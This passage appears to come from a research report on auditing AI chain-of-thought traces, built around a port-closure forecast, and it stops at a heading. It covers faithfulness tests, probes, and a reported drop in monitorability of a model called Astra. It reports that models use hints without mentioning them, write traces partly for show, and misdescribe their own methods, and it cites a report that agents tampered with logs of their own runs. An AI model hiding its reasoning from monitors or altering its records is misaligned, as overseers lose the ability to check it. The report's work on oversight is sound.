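The comparison uses a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the share of runs that give a particular answer without the sentence, and q is the share that give that answer with the sentence, the score is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all the answers. A score of zero means the sentence made no difference to these shares.

In the port trace, the sentence might be "The dockworkers' contract has a year to run, so I'll lower the chance of a strike." Suppose the final figure is below 20% in 40% of the runs without this sentence and 80% of the runs with it. The score is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or 0.38. The auditor would know that the sentence affected the conclusion, whether or not the contract is a good reason.

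Bogdan and colleagues applied resampling to 20 traces that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote for ten mathematics problems. Sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt had more effect than sentences that calculated something. When the researchers instead interrupted the model after each sentence and asked for an answer, calculations had the most effect. The results differ because an earlier plan often makes a calculation almost inevitable, so the effect appears at the plan under resampling and at the calculation under interruption. In the port trace, the crucial sentence may be the one that limits the analysis to labour and weather, well before any probabilities appear.

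The method also measures how one sentence affects a later one, by comparing how often the later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears with and without the earlier one. If "consider a cyberattack" appeared in 30% of runs without the labour-and-weather sentence and in 2% of runs with it, the score would be −0.28. This measure could be useful for exploratory scenarios, which have no final number to compare.

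Twenty traces on ten problems is a small sample, and Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. If a model always gives the same answer, no sentence will appear to matter. The average trace had 144 sentences, so testing each one 100 times would take about 14,400 runs. A model may also restate a removed idea a few lines later. A follow-up paper, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), uses repeated resampling to measure how resilient a sentence is.

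#### Swapping whole traces

An auditor can also separate the part of a cue's influence that passes through the trace from the part that bypasses it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, do this by pairing each prompt with the trace from the other. In the port case, the auditor would collect one trace written with the insurer's note in the prompt and one written without it, then ask for a final answer to each combination. Suppose the answers were these:

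| Prompt | Trace written | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | Without the note | 13% |
| With the note | Without the note | 21% |
| Without the note | With the note | 16% |

The note's direct effect is the rise from 13% to 21%, because the trace stayed the same. Its indirect effect is the rise from 13% to 16%, because only the trace changed. The direct effect is larger, so most of the note's influence here bypasses the written reasoning.

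Zaman and Srivastava applied this analysis to traces that never mentioned the planted hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models and all three sets of questions, so some of the hint's influence on the answer passed through the trace. When the prompt stated the answer outright in a data tag, the direct effect was generally larger. An insurer's note that gives a figure is more like the tag than the opinion. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size in the systems that analysts use.

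### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for an answer before it appears in the text. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the model's final choice from that activity.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of detecting a model's answer partway through its reasoning, using DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At each point in the trace, a probe predicted the final answer, the researchers made the model stop and answer, and a second model read the text so far to check whether the first had settled on an answer. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests general knowledge, the probe could predict the final answer well before the second model could find it in the text. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. On one of these questions, about the phrase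 "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in the model's eventual answer did not change.

On harder questions, from the graduate-level science test GPQA-Diamond, all three methods instead started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on the general-knowledge test and 0.012 on the science test. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of that model's text may have been for show even on hard questions.

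Backtracking was a fairly good sign of real uncertainty. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation about half as often per step in traces where the probe was confident throughout as in other traces. A trace that lowers its estimate of the chance of a strike from 0.6 to 0.4 may therefore reflect real uncertainty. But changes in the probe's confidence did not reliably occur near the sentences that announced a change of mind, so an auditor can't treat each "wait" as the moment when the model changed its answer.

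A probe shows that information is present in a model's internal activity, not that the model uses it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had looked for security flaws in code. Probes detected from its internal activity whether its reasoning included steps such as identifying a flaw, but a classifier given only the text did about as well. The probes might therefore have been picking up only what the model had written.

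Li and colleagues suppressed the pattern that one probe had found to test whether it affected the model's verdict. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed randomly chosen patterns. This is some evidence that the pattern contributed to the verdict, but the random suppressions show that other interference can easily change a verdict too.

An attribution graph maps which internal features contributed to an output and how they influenced one another. Barez and colleagues describe an example in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path amounted to a lookup, "add something near 36 to something near 60", and ran alongside others that did the addition. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. This shows that a model can describe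 a standard method in place of the one it used. The model gave its explanation after answering, however, so the example doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer is equally wrong.

Such a graph could in principle show whether the "25" in the port analysis drew on the insurer's note or on the branches, but Boppana and colleagues say that these tools concentrate on single tokens and scale poorly to long texts. There may also be no compact explanation to find. Li and colleagues ran seven analyses of a model's internals on a case in which an authority's opinion had visibly changed its answers, and none isolated a small mechanism responsible for the change.

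### What a trace explains

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not enough to explain how a model reached its answer. They call a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are properly reasoned, the answer depends on them, and they include all the relevant causes. They doubt that current models can routinely meet this standard, because a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, computes along many paths at once, and a written explanation can describe only one. They worry most about misplaced trust. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in medicine, at 16 of 42 papers.

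Zaman and Srivastava argue that traces can leave things out without being unfaithful, because any readable account of a vast computation has to be selective and can still be accurate. In their cue tests, at least 80% of traces didn't mention the hint that had changed the answer, but in other tests, many of those traces were found to have affected the answer. A later version of the paper extends the work to reasoning models.

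One of their arguments is weaker than it looks, because repeated sampling alone would produce the rise it relies on. They sampled many traces for each question and found that, when the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from Gemma-3-4B mentioned it was close to 90%. They take the rise from one trace to 16 as a sign that models leave the hint out for lack of space. But if each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87^16, or 89%. An auditor who had only one of those traces would still miss the hint 87% of the time. For two other kinds of hint, extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention.

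#### Predicting what the model will do next

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask whether an explanation helps people or other models to predict what the model will do in similar cases. In one test, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first model's verdict on a patient who differs in one or two details. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

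(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For example, a rise from 70% to 79% is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so it scores 30%. The test covered 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Every model's explanations helped, with scores ranging from 11% to 37%. The finding was the same for reasoning traces as for explanations written for users.

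It is less clear that the explanations helped by revealing how the model worked. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Predictions were best with the model's own explanation, which suggests some self-knowledge. But the substitutes improved predictions 88% to 95% as much, depending on the family. Most of the benefit apparently came from having any sensible explanation of the answer, perhaps because capable models tend to decide such cases on similar grounds.

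Some explanations did much worse than the average. For 5% to 15% of them, depending on which model wrote them, all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Average scores were lowest on these moral dilemmas (6%) and highest on diabetes cases (43%). Choices about war or public policy may resemble the dilemmas more than the diabetes cases.

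*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it helped them predict the model's behaviour. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a newer test with human users and model judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

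#### Informative without being faithful

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in 2025 that a trace can be informative even when it is unfaithful. Young's keyword counts support this, since the hint's keywords appeared in 88% of traces but only 33% of answers. A trace that mentions the insurer's note can give an investigator a clue even if it misstates how much the note mattered.

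Li and colleagues note a related distinction, from Emmons and colleagues, between text that rationalises an answer and text that the model uses to compute it. When a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing, the model has to do some of its reasoning in the text, where a monitor can read it. This is less reassuring for newer models that can do more without writing, such as GPT-6 Astra, whose monitorability OpenAI says has fallen substantially.

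The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues would keep using traces to communicate, but run causal tests before relying on them. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average gain may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. On this evidence, an auditor can use a trace to find leads and guess how the model will behave in a similar case, but can't rely on a single trace to explain why the model output 25%.

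### From test questions to scenario analysis

The finding most likely to carry over to scenario analysis is that models use information without acknowledging it. This has appeared in old and new models from several laboratories, on questions of opinion as well as fact. But the rates vary with the cue, the model and the judge, so nobody can infer from a score on multiple-choice questions that a port trace has, say, a 75% chance of being faithful.

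It is unclear which of Boppana and colleagues' two tests scenario analysis resembles more. The length of a port analysis doesn't show that the model needed the text, because the model may have started with a rough idea of how often ports close and then written three pages about it. An auditor can check this with little effort by asking for the figure 50 times with no written reasoning. If the answers cluster around 25%, the model probably didn't need the tree to reach that figure, though it may still have used it.

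Probes would be harder to transfer. Boppana and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of questions with four options each. Training one for port closures would require a large set of scenario analyses with recorded conclusions, and an exploratory set of stories has no single conclusion to predict. Mayne and colleagues worked with yes-or-no classifications and call the extension to free text an open problem, but their basic test is easy to adapt. The auditor shows a colleague the port tree, asks them to predict the model's answer if the dockworkers' contract had already expired, and then runs that case. A second colleague makes the same prediction without seeing the tree. Over a few dozen such changes, comparing the two colleagues' accuracy would show whether the tree helps predict the model's behaviour.

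Models used for scenario analysis must also reason from premises that conflict with real-world knowledge. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) applied the thought-anchor method to logic problems with such premises. The most influential sentences recalled facts or expressed uncertainty, apparently because real-world knowledge kept interfering. When the prompt had the model first acknowledge that the premises were counterfactual, sentences that planned and calculated became the most influential, and accuracy improved. So if a client asks a model to suppose that the courts can no longer stop strikes, an auditor might look for sentences that assume current law still applies. These logic problems had definite answers, though, so crisis games, in which models give reasons for moves that have no right answer, are closer to scenario analysis.

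For the port analysis itself, an auditor can test the three explanations for the 25% with changes of the kinds described above:

| Possible source of the 25% | Change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer's note | Change the note's figure to 10% | The answer moves towards 10% |
| An unstated allowance for other causes | Ask only about strikes and storms | The answer falls to about 13% |
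| Misreading 0.012 as 0.12 | Write the storm branch as "1.2%" and let the model finish | The answer falls to about 13% |

Each test needs many runs, for the same reason that any counterfactual rerun does. The first two require only control of the prompt, while the third requires the raw trace and a way to restart the model partway through it. In the first test, the auditor should also check whether the tree changes. If the chance of a strike falls whenever the insurer's figure does, the model is adjusting its premises to match the note. If the answer changes but the tree doesn't, the note is affecting the answer directly, not through the tree. If none of the three changes affects the answer, the 25% probably has a source that the auditor hasn't thought of.

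## Can auditors still see and read the reasoning?

An auditor needs the raw trace to restart a model partway through its port analysis, but most customers of the leading AI companies never receive one. Even an auditor who has a trace may find less in it than a year ago, because some of the newest models write down less of their reasoning.

### What an outside analyst receives

Luo and colleagues noted that customers of closed models usually get only answers or summaries. An auditor can check the argument in a summary, but if a step is missing, they can't tell whether the model skipped it or the summary left it out.

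Davies and Bearman say companies withhold traces because competitors could train their own models on them and because traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. A third reason may be that, if customers could read every trace, a company would be tempted to train its models to write presentable ones. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in a trace can teach a model to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, OpenAI restates its commitment not to apply training pressure directly to the traces of its frontier models. That commitment is easier to keep while the traces stay private, but the privacy does not help customers.

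Some outsiders get more access. Several developers shared internal models and raw reasoning traces with METR for a pilot risk assessment, and Google DeepMind says it may grant similar access for a specific assurance purpose. Such access can be brief. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, reports that the evaluator Apollo Research had Astra for three days and could see its traces on two of them. Apollo had no access to the traces of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

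Davies and Bearman want developers to give embedded evaluators, verification organisations, governments and accredited researchers access to raw traces. That might include an intelligence agency, but probably not an analyst at a shipping company.

An analyst who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, can keep the whole reasoning trace, restart the model at any sentence and store the exact version of the model for later, all without needing permission. Gema and colleagues, Young, and Boppana and colleagues all used open-weight models in their faithfulness tests, so their results may not describe the closed models that many clients pay for.

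Full access to a trace doesn't guarantee that it is informative. Some developers of open-weight models have graded the trace as well as the answer during training, which could teach a model to write whatever scores well. Before choosing a model for its traces, an analyst should look up how its developer trained it.

A client with a closed model could also ask an open-weight model the port question and read its trace. If both models gave the same answer, that trace might help predict the closed model's answers in similar cases, since Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from other models helped nearly as much as a model's own. But it couldn't show how the closed model arrived at its 25%.

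### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025), OpenAI described reading reasoning traces as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, but worried that this advantage was fragile. Nine months later, it disclosed that Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models.

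In the tests behind that statement, a second model, the monitor, has to work out something about how Astra did a task after Astra has finished it. For example, the researchers plant a hint in the prompt and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced Astra's answer. The monitor sees the prompt along with the trace, the actions and answers, or all of these. Its score is essentially the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% would score 0.72, and one that flags everything would score zero.

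The monitor scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths when it was given only the trace. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter traces, which often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs and are more often empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra's traces were long. But Astra wrote much less than GPT-5.6 Sol at the same "medium" reasoning setting, so a client who switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra and kept the old settings would probably get a less detailed record.

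Some of the loss remained even in long traces. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of that opinion. Similarly, if the port's client mentions expecting a strike, Astra might raise its estimate and support it with an apparently neutral argument about contracts. However, Astra acknowledged the patient's opinion in its final answers more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In Young's tests on other models, answers revealed far less than traces, but an auditor working with Astra should read both closely.

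OpenAI designed many of these tests to show whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour, which a port analysis usually doesn't involve. The results still matter to an auditor, because a trace that leaves out evidence a monitor needs may also leave out premises the auditor should check.

### How much a model can do without writing

A model can write down less of its reasoning if it can do more of it internally. Researchers measure this ability by making the model answer immediately, with no written reasoning. Some of OpenAI's tasks require an immediate number, so that the model can't work through the problem in its answer or a tool call instead.

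Researchers describe the difficulty of the problems a model can solve without written reasoning by how long a person would need. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the 50% time horizon, which is the typical human time for tasks that the model gets right half the time. A three-minute horizon means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that typically take a person three minutes, however long the model itself runs.

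UK AISI tested models on mathematics problems and judged difficulty by how long a strong competition student would take. Without writing any steps, Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. No model tested before it got past about six minutes. Both times are estimates and come from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

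A separate test gave a similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra came close to solving everything in the test. Redwood Research had estimated that GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes and that horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019. At that rate, the horizon would take more than two years to grow from three minutes to 15, and almost four years to reach 40.

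The port tree needs four multiplications and one addition. A good student could do them in a minute or two, so Astra could probably compute this tree, and much larger ones, without writing anything. Competition problems contain everything the solver needs, but a port analysis also needs facts about unions and courts, and a model that searches for them leaves a record in its tool calls. The tests also prevent Astra from writing, so they don't measure how much it leaves out when it is free to write.

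OpenAI has no current plans to offer customers the setting that turns reasoning off. This makes it harder to check whether Astra needed its trace, because an auditor can't reliably collect 50 answers produced without one. Prompting for only a number may hide the reasoning without preventing it.

### Why traces reveal less

OpenAI's November study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), examines how the way companies build models affects monitorability. It uses two proxies for monitorability, which are how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning and how well it can follow instructions about its own trace, called controllability. To measure controllability, researchers pair an ordinary test question with an instruction such as "use only lowercase letters" or "avoid these words", and count the traces that comply.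 High controllability makes a trace less trustworthy, because the model can change what it writes without necessarily changing how it reaches the answer.

In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and none followed instructions about their reasoning more than 15.4% of the time. By September, among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, and it wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk before answering the question correctly.

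Analysts are unlikely to ask for that, but they do ask for tidy reasoning. If a company's standard prompt requires the headings "Labour", "Weather" and "Conclusion", a highly controllable model can produce a trace that follows those headings even if it reached its figure some other way.

The study's findings differ by stage of development:

| What changes | Effect that Pachocki and colleagues report |
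|---|---|
| Pretraining: the model predicts text better | It can do more without writing |
| Architecture: some changes to the network's design | It can do more without writing |
| Reinforcement learning: the model gets rewards for succeeding at tasks | Controllability can rise |
| Training on text that models wrote | Controllability can rise |

The measure for pretraining is perplexity, where lower is better. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link between lower perplexity and less monitorable reasoning, and asks all the leading laboratories to publish their own figures. If the link is causal, the problem will be hard to avoid, because developers lower perplexity to make models more capable.

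The evidence on reinforcement learning is less consistent. In OpenAI's March tests, reinforcement learning cut a small open model's controllability by more than a factor of ten. But Astra's controllability rose during its training. In September OpenAI was still investigating why, though it was fairly confident that direct grading of the traces was not the cause.

Pachocki and colleagues call their two measures imperfect, but conclude that as models grow more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their traces. UK AISI's Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) are also concerned, reporting in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

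Extra training might reverse part of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's output, measured by how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about that output. If outputs of 13% and 25% seem equally likely beforehand and the trace rules out 13%, it has supplied one bit of information. The method improved monitorability in three models whose traces had become less monitorable, and also in models whose traces had not.

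That is encouraging for people who want to detect unsafe answers, but it is less clear that it would help an auditor. A port trace consisting only of "about 25%" would predict the answer perfectly, yet it would not include any mention of the insurer's note.

### Whether people can follow what is there

Legibility is how easily a person can follow a trace, whether or not it is correct or faithful. A long trace can still be illegible. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) reports a podcast interview with Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who reads models' raw traces for a living. Schoen said that words such as "craft", "vantage" and "marinade" became far more common during training, and estimated that they had roughly their normal English meaning only about a third of the time. When OpenAI published traces from one incident involving its agents, it added plain-language interpretations, presumably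 because readers would have struggled with the originals.

Davies and Bearman propose that developers report legibility on a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). Researchers would calibrate a model judge against human ratings, and the judge would then score each trace on whether someone with the user's command of the language could follow it without outside help. Developers would publish the average score for each type of task, using traces from tasks the model solved.

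An average can hide the traces that matter most. Nine traces that score 4 and one that scores 0 have an excellent average of 3.6, even if the one that scores 0 is the port analysis. Limiting the test to solved tasks also leaves out work like scenario analysis, where nobody knows at the time whether the model got the answer right. And the scale doesn't measure completeness. Anyone can follow a one-line trace, and the original port tree would probably score 4 despite its wrong total.

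Legibility is one of five indicators that Davies and Bearman want developers to publish. They compared the public disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026:

| Indicator | What it would tell outsiders | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Access to traces and details of the architecture | Whether the model still needs written reasoning | Limited sharing with selected evaluators |
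| Legibility | Whether people can read the trace | All three report evidence; Google DeepMind uses the proposed measure |
| Faithfulness | Whether the trace reflects the model's reasoning | Anthropic and OpenAI report some tests; Google DeepMind does not do so systematically |
| Detection | How often harmful behaviour gets past a monitor | All three report results, from different tests |
| Uplift | How much the trace adds to watching actions alone | All three report results that are hard to compare |

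No developer reports all five indicators. Davies and Bearman write that each one has been reported by at least one developer, which they take as a sign that full reporting is feasible. This is a little generous, because they find that none of the three developers publishes all the faithfulness tests they recommend. The developers also ran most of the evaluations themselves, and outsiders can't repeat them without the traces.

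Some of what developers report is encouraging. Google DeepMind says its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is harder to monitor than past models, but that its traces remain "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". OpenAI says it has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. This suggests that when a task is too hard for Astra to do without writing out its reasoning, that reasoning would still be readable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes preserving monitorability as a core research goal, and also calls for auditing methods that look beyond the trace.

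Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned against a race that makes models impossible to monitor. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to evaluate and report monitorability. OpenAI did report the decline in monitorability, but still released Astra.

### What a usable record holds

A short, tidy trace used to suggest that the problem was easy or that the model had skipped something. With a model like Astra, it may also mean that the model did much of the work without writing it down. An auditor can't recover that work from the text, so the rest of the audit trail has to make it possible to test the answer from outside:

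| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| Every prompt, including standing instructions and earlier messages | They can change both the answer and the form of the trace |
| Sources, exactly as the model received them | Web pages change, and one of them may have supplied the figure |
| Tool calls and their results | They record searches and calculations that the model may not describe |
| Exact model version and date | Two versions can write very different amounts about the same question |
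| Settings, especially reasoning effort | The same model writes more at some settings than at others |
| The trace, labelled "raw", "summary", "empty" or "not supplied" | An empty trace and a withheld one mean different things |
| The final answer in full | It may acknowledge an influence that the trace omits |
| Every rerun, including those that nobody used | Together they show how much the answer varies and what changes it |

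Ordinary software should write this log and store it where the model can't edit it. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own runs. If an analyst asks a chatbot to list its sources at the end of a session, that list is also generated text and can't replace the log.

Suppose Astra answers the port question with the trace "Labour and storm risks; about 25%." That line is readable, but it doesn't explain the 25%. But the log contains a search that returned the insurer's note. The auditor supplies the saved sources directly, turns off searching and runs the analysis 50 times with the note and 50 times without it. If the answers average 24% with the note and 14% without it, the note accounts for most of the gap between the tree and the conclusion. The auditor can learn this without a raw trace, but the test doesn't show whether the insurer was right.

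Reruns are the hardest part of the record to add later. A provider may withdraw the model or change the version behind the same name. If the version has changed, a different answer could be due to either the missing note or the new model. The analyst should therefore do the important reruns during the original analysis. With an open-weight model, the organisation can also archive the parameters and the software that runs them, and repeat the test years later.

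## Do audits catch hidden assumptions and logical flaws?

A complete log lets an auditor rerun an analysis, but someone first has to notice what might be wrong with it. The wrong total in the port tree is easy to spot, but the assumption that a strike lasts more than 30 days unless a court stops it is much harder to find because the model never wrote it down. Researchers have built tools to find both kinds of error, and most use one language model to examine another's reasoning.

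### Filling in the missing premise

Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion an enthymeme. "The weather report predicts rain, so take an umbrella" leaves out the rule that people should take umbrellas when the report predicts rain. Analysts who run a key assumptions check look for such premises by hand. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, automate part of the search:

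1. The language model DeepSeek v3.2 reads the premise and the claim, then writes one to three short statements that lead from one to the other.
2. A parser turns each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, and a program converts the graphs into logical formulas.
3. Software compares the parts of the formulas and treats two parts as identical if they are close enough in meaning. "Tiger walks" and "tiger moves" score 0.85, above a threshold of 0.6. Another small model marks parts that contradict each other.
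4. A solver combines the premises with the denial of the claim. If the combination is inconsistent, the claim follows.

They tested this on very short stories, where the missing premise explains how one event fits with another, and on everyday arguments. The table shows how often the solver found that the claim followed, in 250 examples of each where it should:

| Added premises | Stories | Arguments |
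|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 28% |
| The correct one from the dataset | 52% | 29% |
| One from DeepSeek | 62% | 48% |
| Two from DeepSeek | 66% | 50% |
| Three from DeepSeek | 72% | 56% |

A program that answered "it follows" every time would score 100% on this test, so the large gains could be misleading. Feng and Hunter also ran a fairer test, in which half the examples had added premises that led to a different conclusion. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of real cases a system finds with the share of its finds that are real. With three premises from DeepSeek, the best F1 for recognising claims that follow was 0.67 on stories and 0.58 on arguments, no better than the 0.67 from answering "it follows" every time.

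The dataset's own correct premises barely helped, which is also odd. The solver can use a premise only if its translated wording is close to the claim's. DeepSeek had seen the claim before writing, and a longer chain contains more phrases that could match. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra vocabulary rather than better logic.

A follow-up study, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026), used a harder collection of 112 short argumentative texts. The system had to decide whether one statement supports another, attacks it or has no bearing on it. It was right 42.6% of the time with no added premises, 51.2% with one and 55.5% with four, compared with 33.3% for guessing. However, the prompt gave DeepSeek the correct relation in advance, and the researchers added no premises to the unrelated pairs. Someone auditing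 the port tree doesn't know in advance whether a step supports the conclusion, because the audit is meant to find that out.

### Several premises for one gap

One of Feng and Hunter's examples is the argument that landfills are bad for handling trash because they produce a lot of odour. When Feng and Hunter asked for a single missing premise, DeepSeek wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact. When they asked for a chain, it wrote that odour indicates poor decomposition, which releases harmful gases, which pollute the air and damage people's health. Hardly anyone would dispute the single premise, but the chain includes several claims about chemistry and medicine that could be false, and the original argument might still be sound if they were.

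An auditor can't choose between the two by logic alone. The statement "if landfills smell, they are bad for handling trash" would also connect the premise to the conclusion, and a statement of that form can connect any premise to any conclusion. In the experiments on stories and arguments, the prompt asked DeepSeek for another chain, from the same premise to a neutral or opposite conclusion. If a model can connect the same premise to opposite conclusions, an auditor has little reason to think that a particular connection was part of the original reasoning.

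The labour branch of the port tree has a similar gap between "no court order ends the strike" and "the port closes for more than 30 days". At least three premises would fill it:

| Possible premise | Evidence that would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Dock strikes that no court stops last more than 30 days | Records of shorter ones |
| The union will strike until its fund runs out, which takes six weeks | The union's accounts |
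| Strikes last at least three weeks, and clearing the backlog keeps the port shut for two more | A port that reopened while clearing its backlog |

An auditor might test whether the model relied on the strike fund by adding that the fund will last only two weeks. A lower estimate suggests that it did, but the estimate may also fall because the fund is new information that played no part in the original answer. A useful second test is to tell the model that the fund will last six weeks. If the original estimate already assumed this, it should barely move.

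Often the auditor doesn't need to determine which premise the model assumed. All three imply that a strike will shut the port for more than 30 days unless a court stops it, and the branch depends on that claim whatever the model assumed. The auditor could test the claim directly against past closures. The model's actual assumption matters more if the client plans to use the same model for other ports, where strike funds and backlogs differ.

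### Asking critical questions

An auditor can also find what an argument leaves out by asking questions about it. The philosopher Douglas Walton and others catalogued common types of argument, each with its own critical questions. For an appeal to an expert, the questions include whether the source is an expert in the relevant field, what evidence the opinion rests on and whether other experts agree. If the port's 25% came from an insurer's note, the auditor could ask whether it is the insurer's forecast or a figure the insurer uses to set premiums, which might include a margin for profit.

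A model can produce dozens of such questions in seconds, so the auditor needs to rank them. One way is by how much the answer could change the conclusion. The answer to "How many dock strikes that no court stopped ended within 30 days?" could nearly halve the tree's total, while the answer to "What happens if a storm hits during a strike?" would barely change it.

*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes an auditing system that can decline to answer when it can't settle a dispute. It instead lists the answers still in contention, the evidence it lacks and a "pivotal question" that would decide the matter. This would suit scenario analysis, where analysts often need to consult an expert, such as a labour lawyer, to settle a question. The paper doesn't report how good the questions are, and the closest evidence on people is still Murukannaiah and colleagues' small study of students.

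An auditor's question can also introduce an assumption that the audit then appears to uncover. In one of Chang and Geng's examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly calculated that 12 fruits were left. The auditor mentioned a user's suggestion of 17 and asked, "Are there hidden fruits?" The model then assumed five unmentioned fruits and changed its answer to 17. Asking a model whether its port analysis included an allowance for cyberattacks could have the same effect.

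### Looking for the first wrong step

In tests of error-finding in mathematics, a model often has to identify the first wrong step in a worked solution with numbered steps, or confirm that every step is right. The tests focus on the first wrong step because later steps tend to be wrong as a result of it. This works well when each step is plainly right or wrong. The first wrong step in the port tree is its total, and a model that can check school arithmetic should find it.

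But the tree's most consequential weaknesses are missing steps rather than wrong ones. It has no step for how long a strike lasts and none for a cyberattack, so a model could get a perfect score on such a test and still overlook both.

Tests on everyday argument more often ask a model to recognise or name a fallacy, but many real mistakes don't fit neatly under one name. Suppose a trace contains the sentence "The last strike followed a change of union leader, so this year's change will cause another." One reader might call this a post hoc fallacy, which treats an earlier event as the cause of a later one just because it came first. Another might call it a generalisation from a single case. A test that accepts only one label would mark one of them wrong, even though both found the flaw.

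### An auditor that never sees the answer

RAudit, which Chang and Geng published in January 2026, covers both mathematics and a harder kind of everyday reasoning, about cause and effect. Its auditor is a language model that never sees the correct answer. It gives a reasoning trace four scores between 0 and 1:

- Validity: does the conclusion follow from the steps?
- Evidence: does every claim have support?
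- Alternatives: did the model consider competing explanations?
- Causal fit: is the evidence of the right type for the claim?

If the combined score is below 0.8, the auditor criticises the trace and the model tries again, up to five times. Combining the scores can let high ones offset a low one. With equal weights, a port analysis that scored 1 for validity, evidence and causal fit would need only 0.2 for alternatives to reach 0.8, so it could pass even if it left out an entire cause of closures.

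Causal fit uses a distinction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Knowing what would happen if someone changed one thing takes more evidence than observing that two things occur together, and knowing what would have happened in a past case if something had been different takes more still. For example, even if strikes have been shorter when courts intervened, a court order might not shorten a current strike, because courts may intervene mostly in disputes that are close to settlement anyway.

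#### Mathematics

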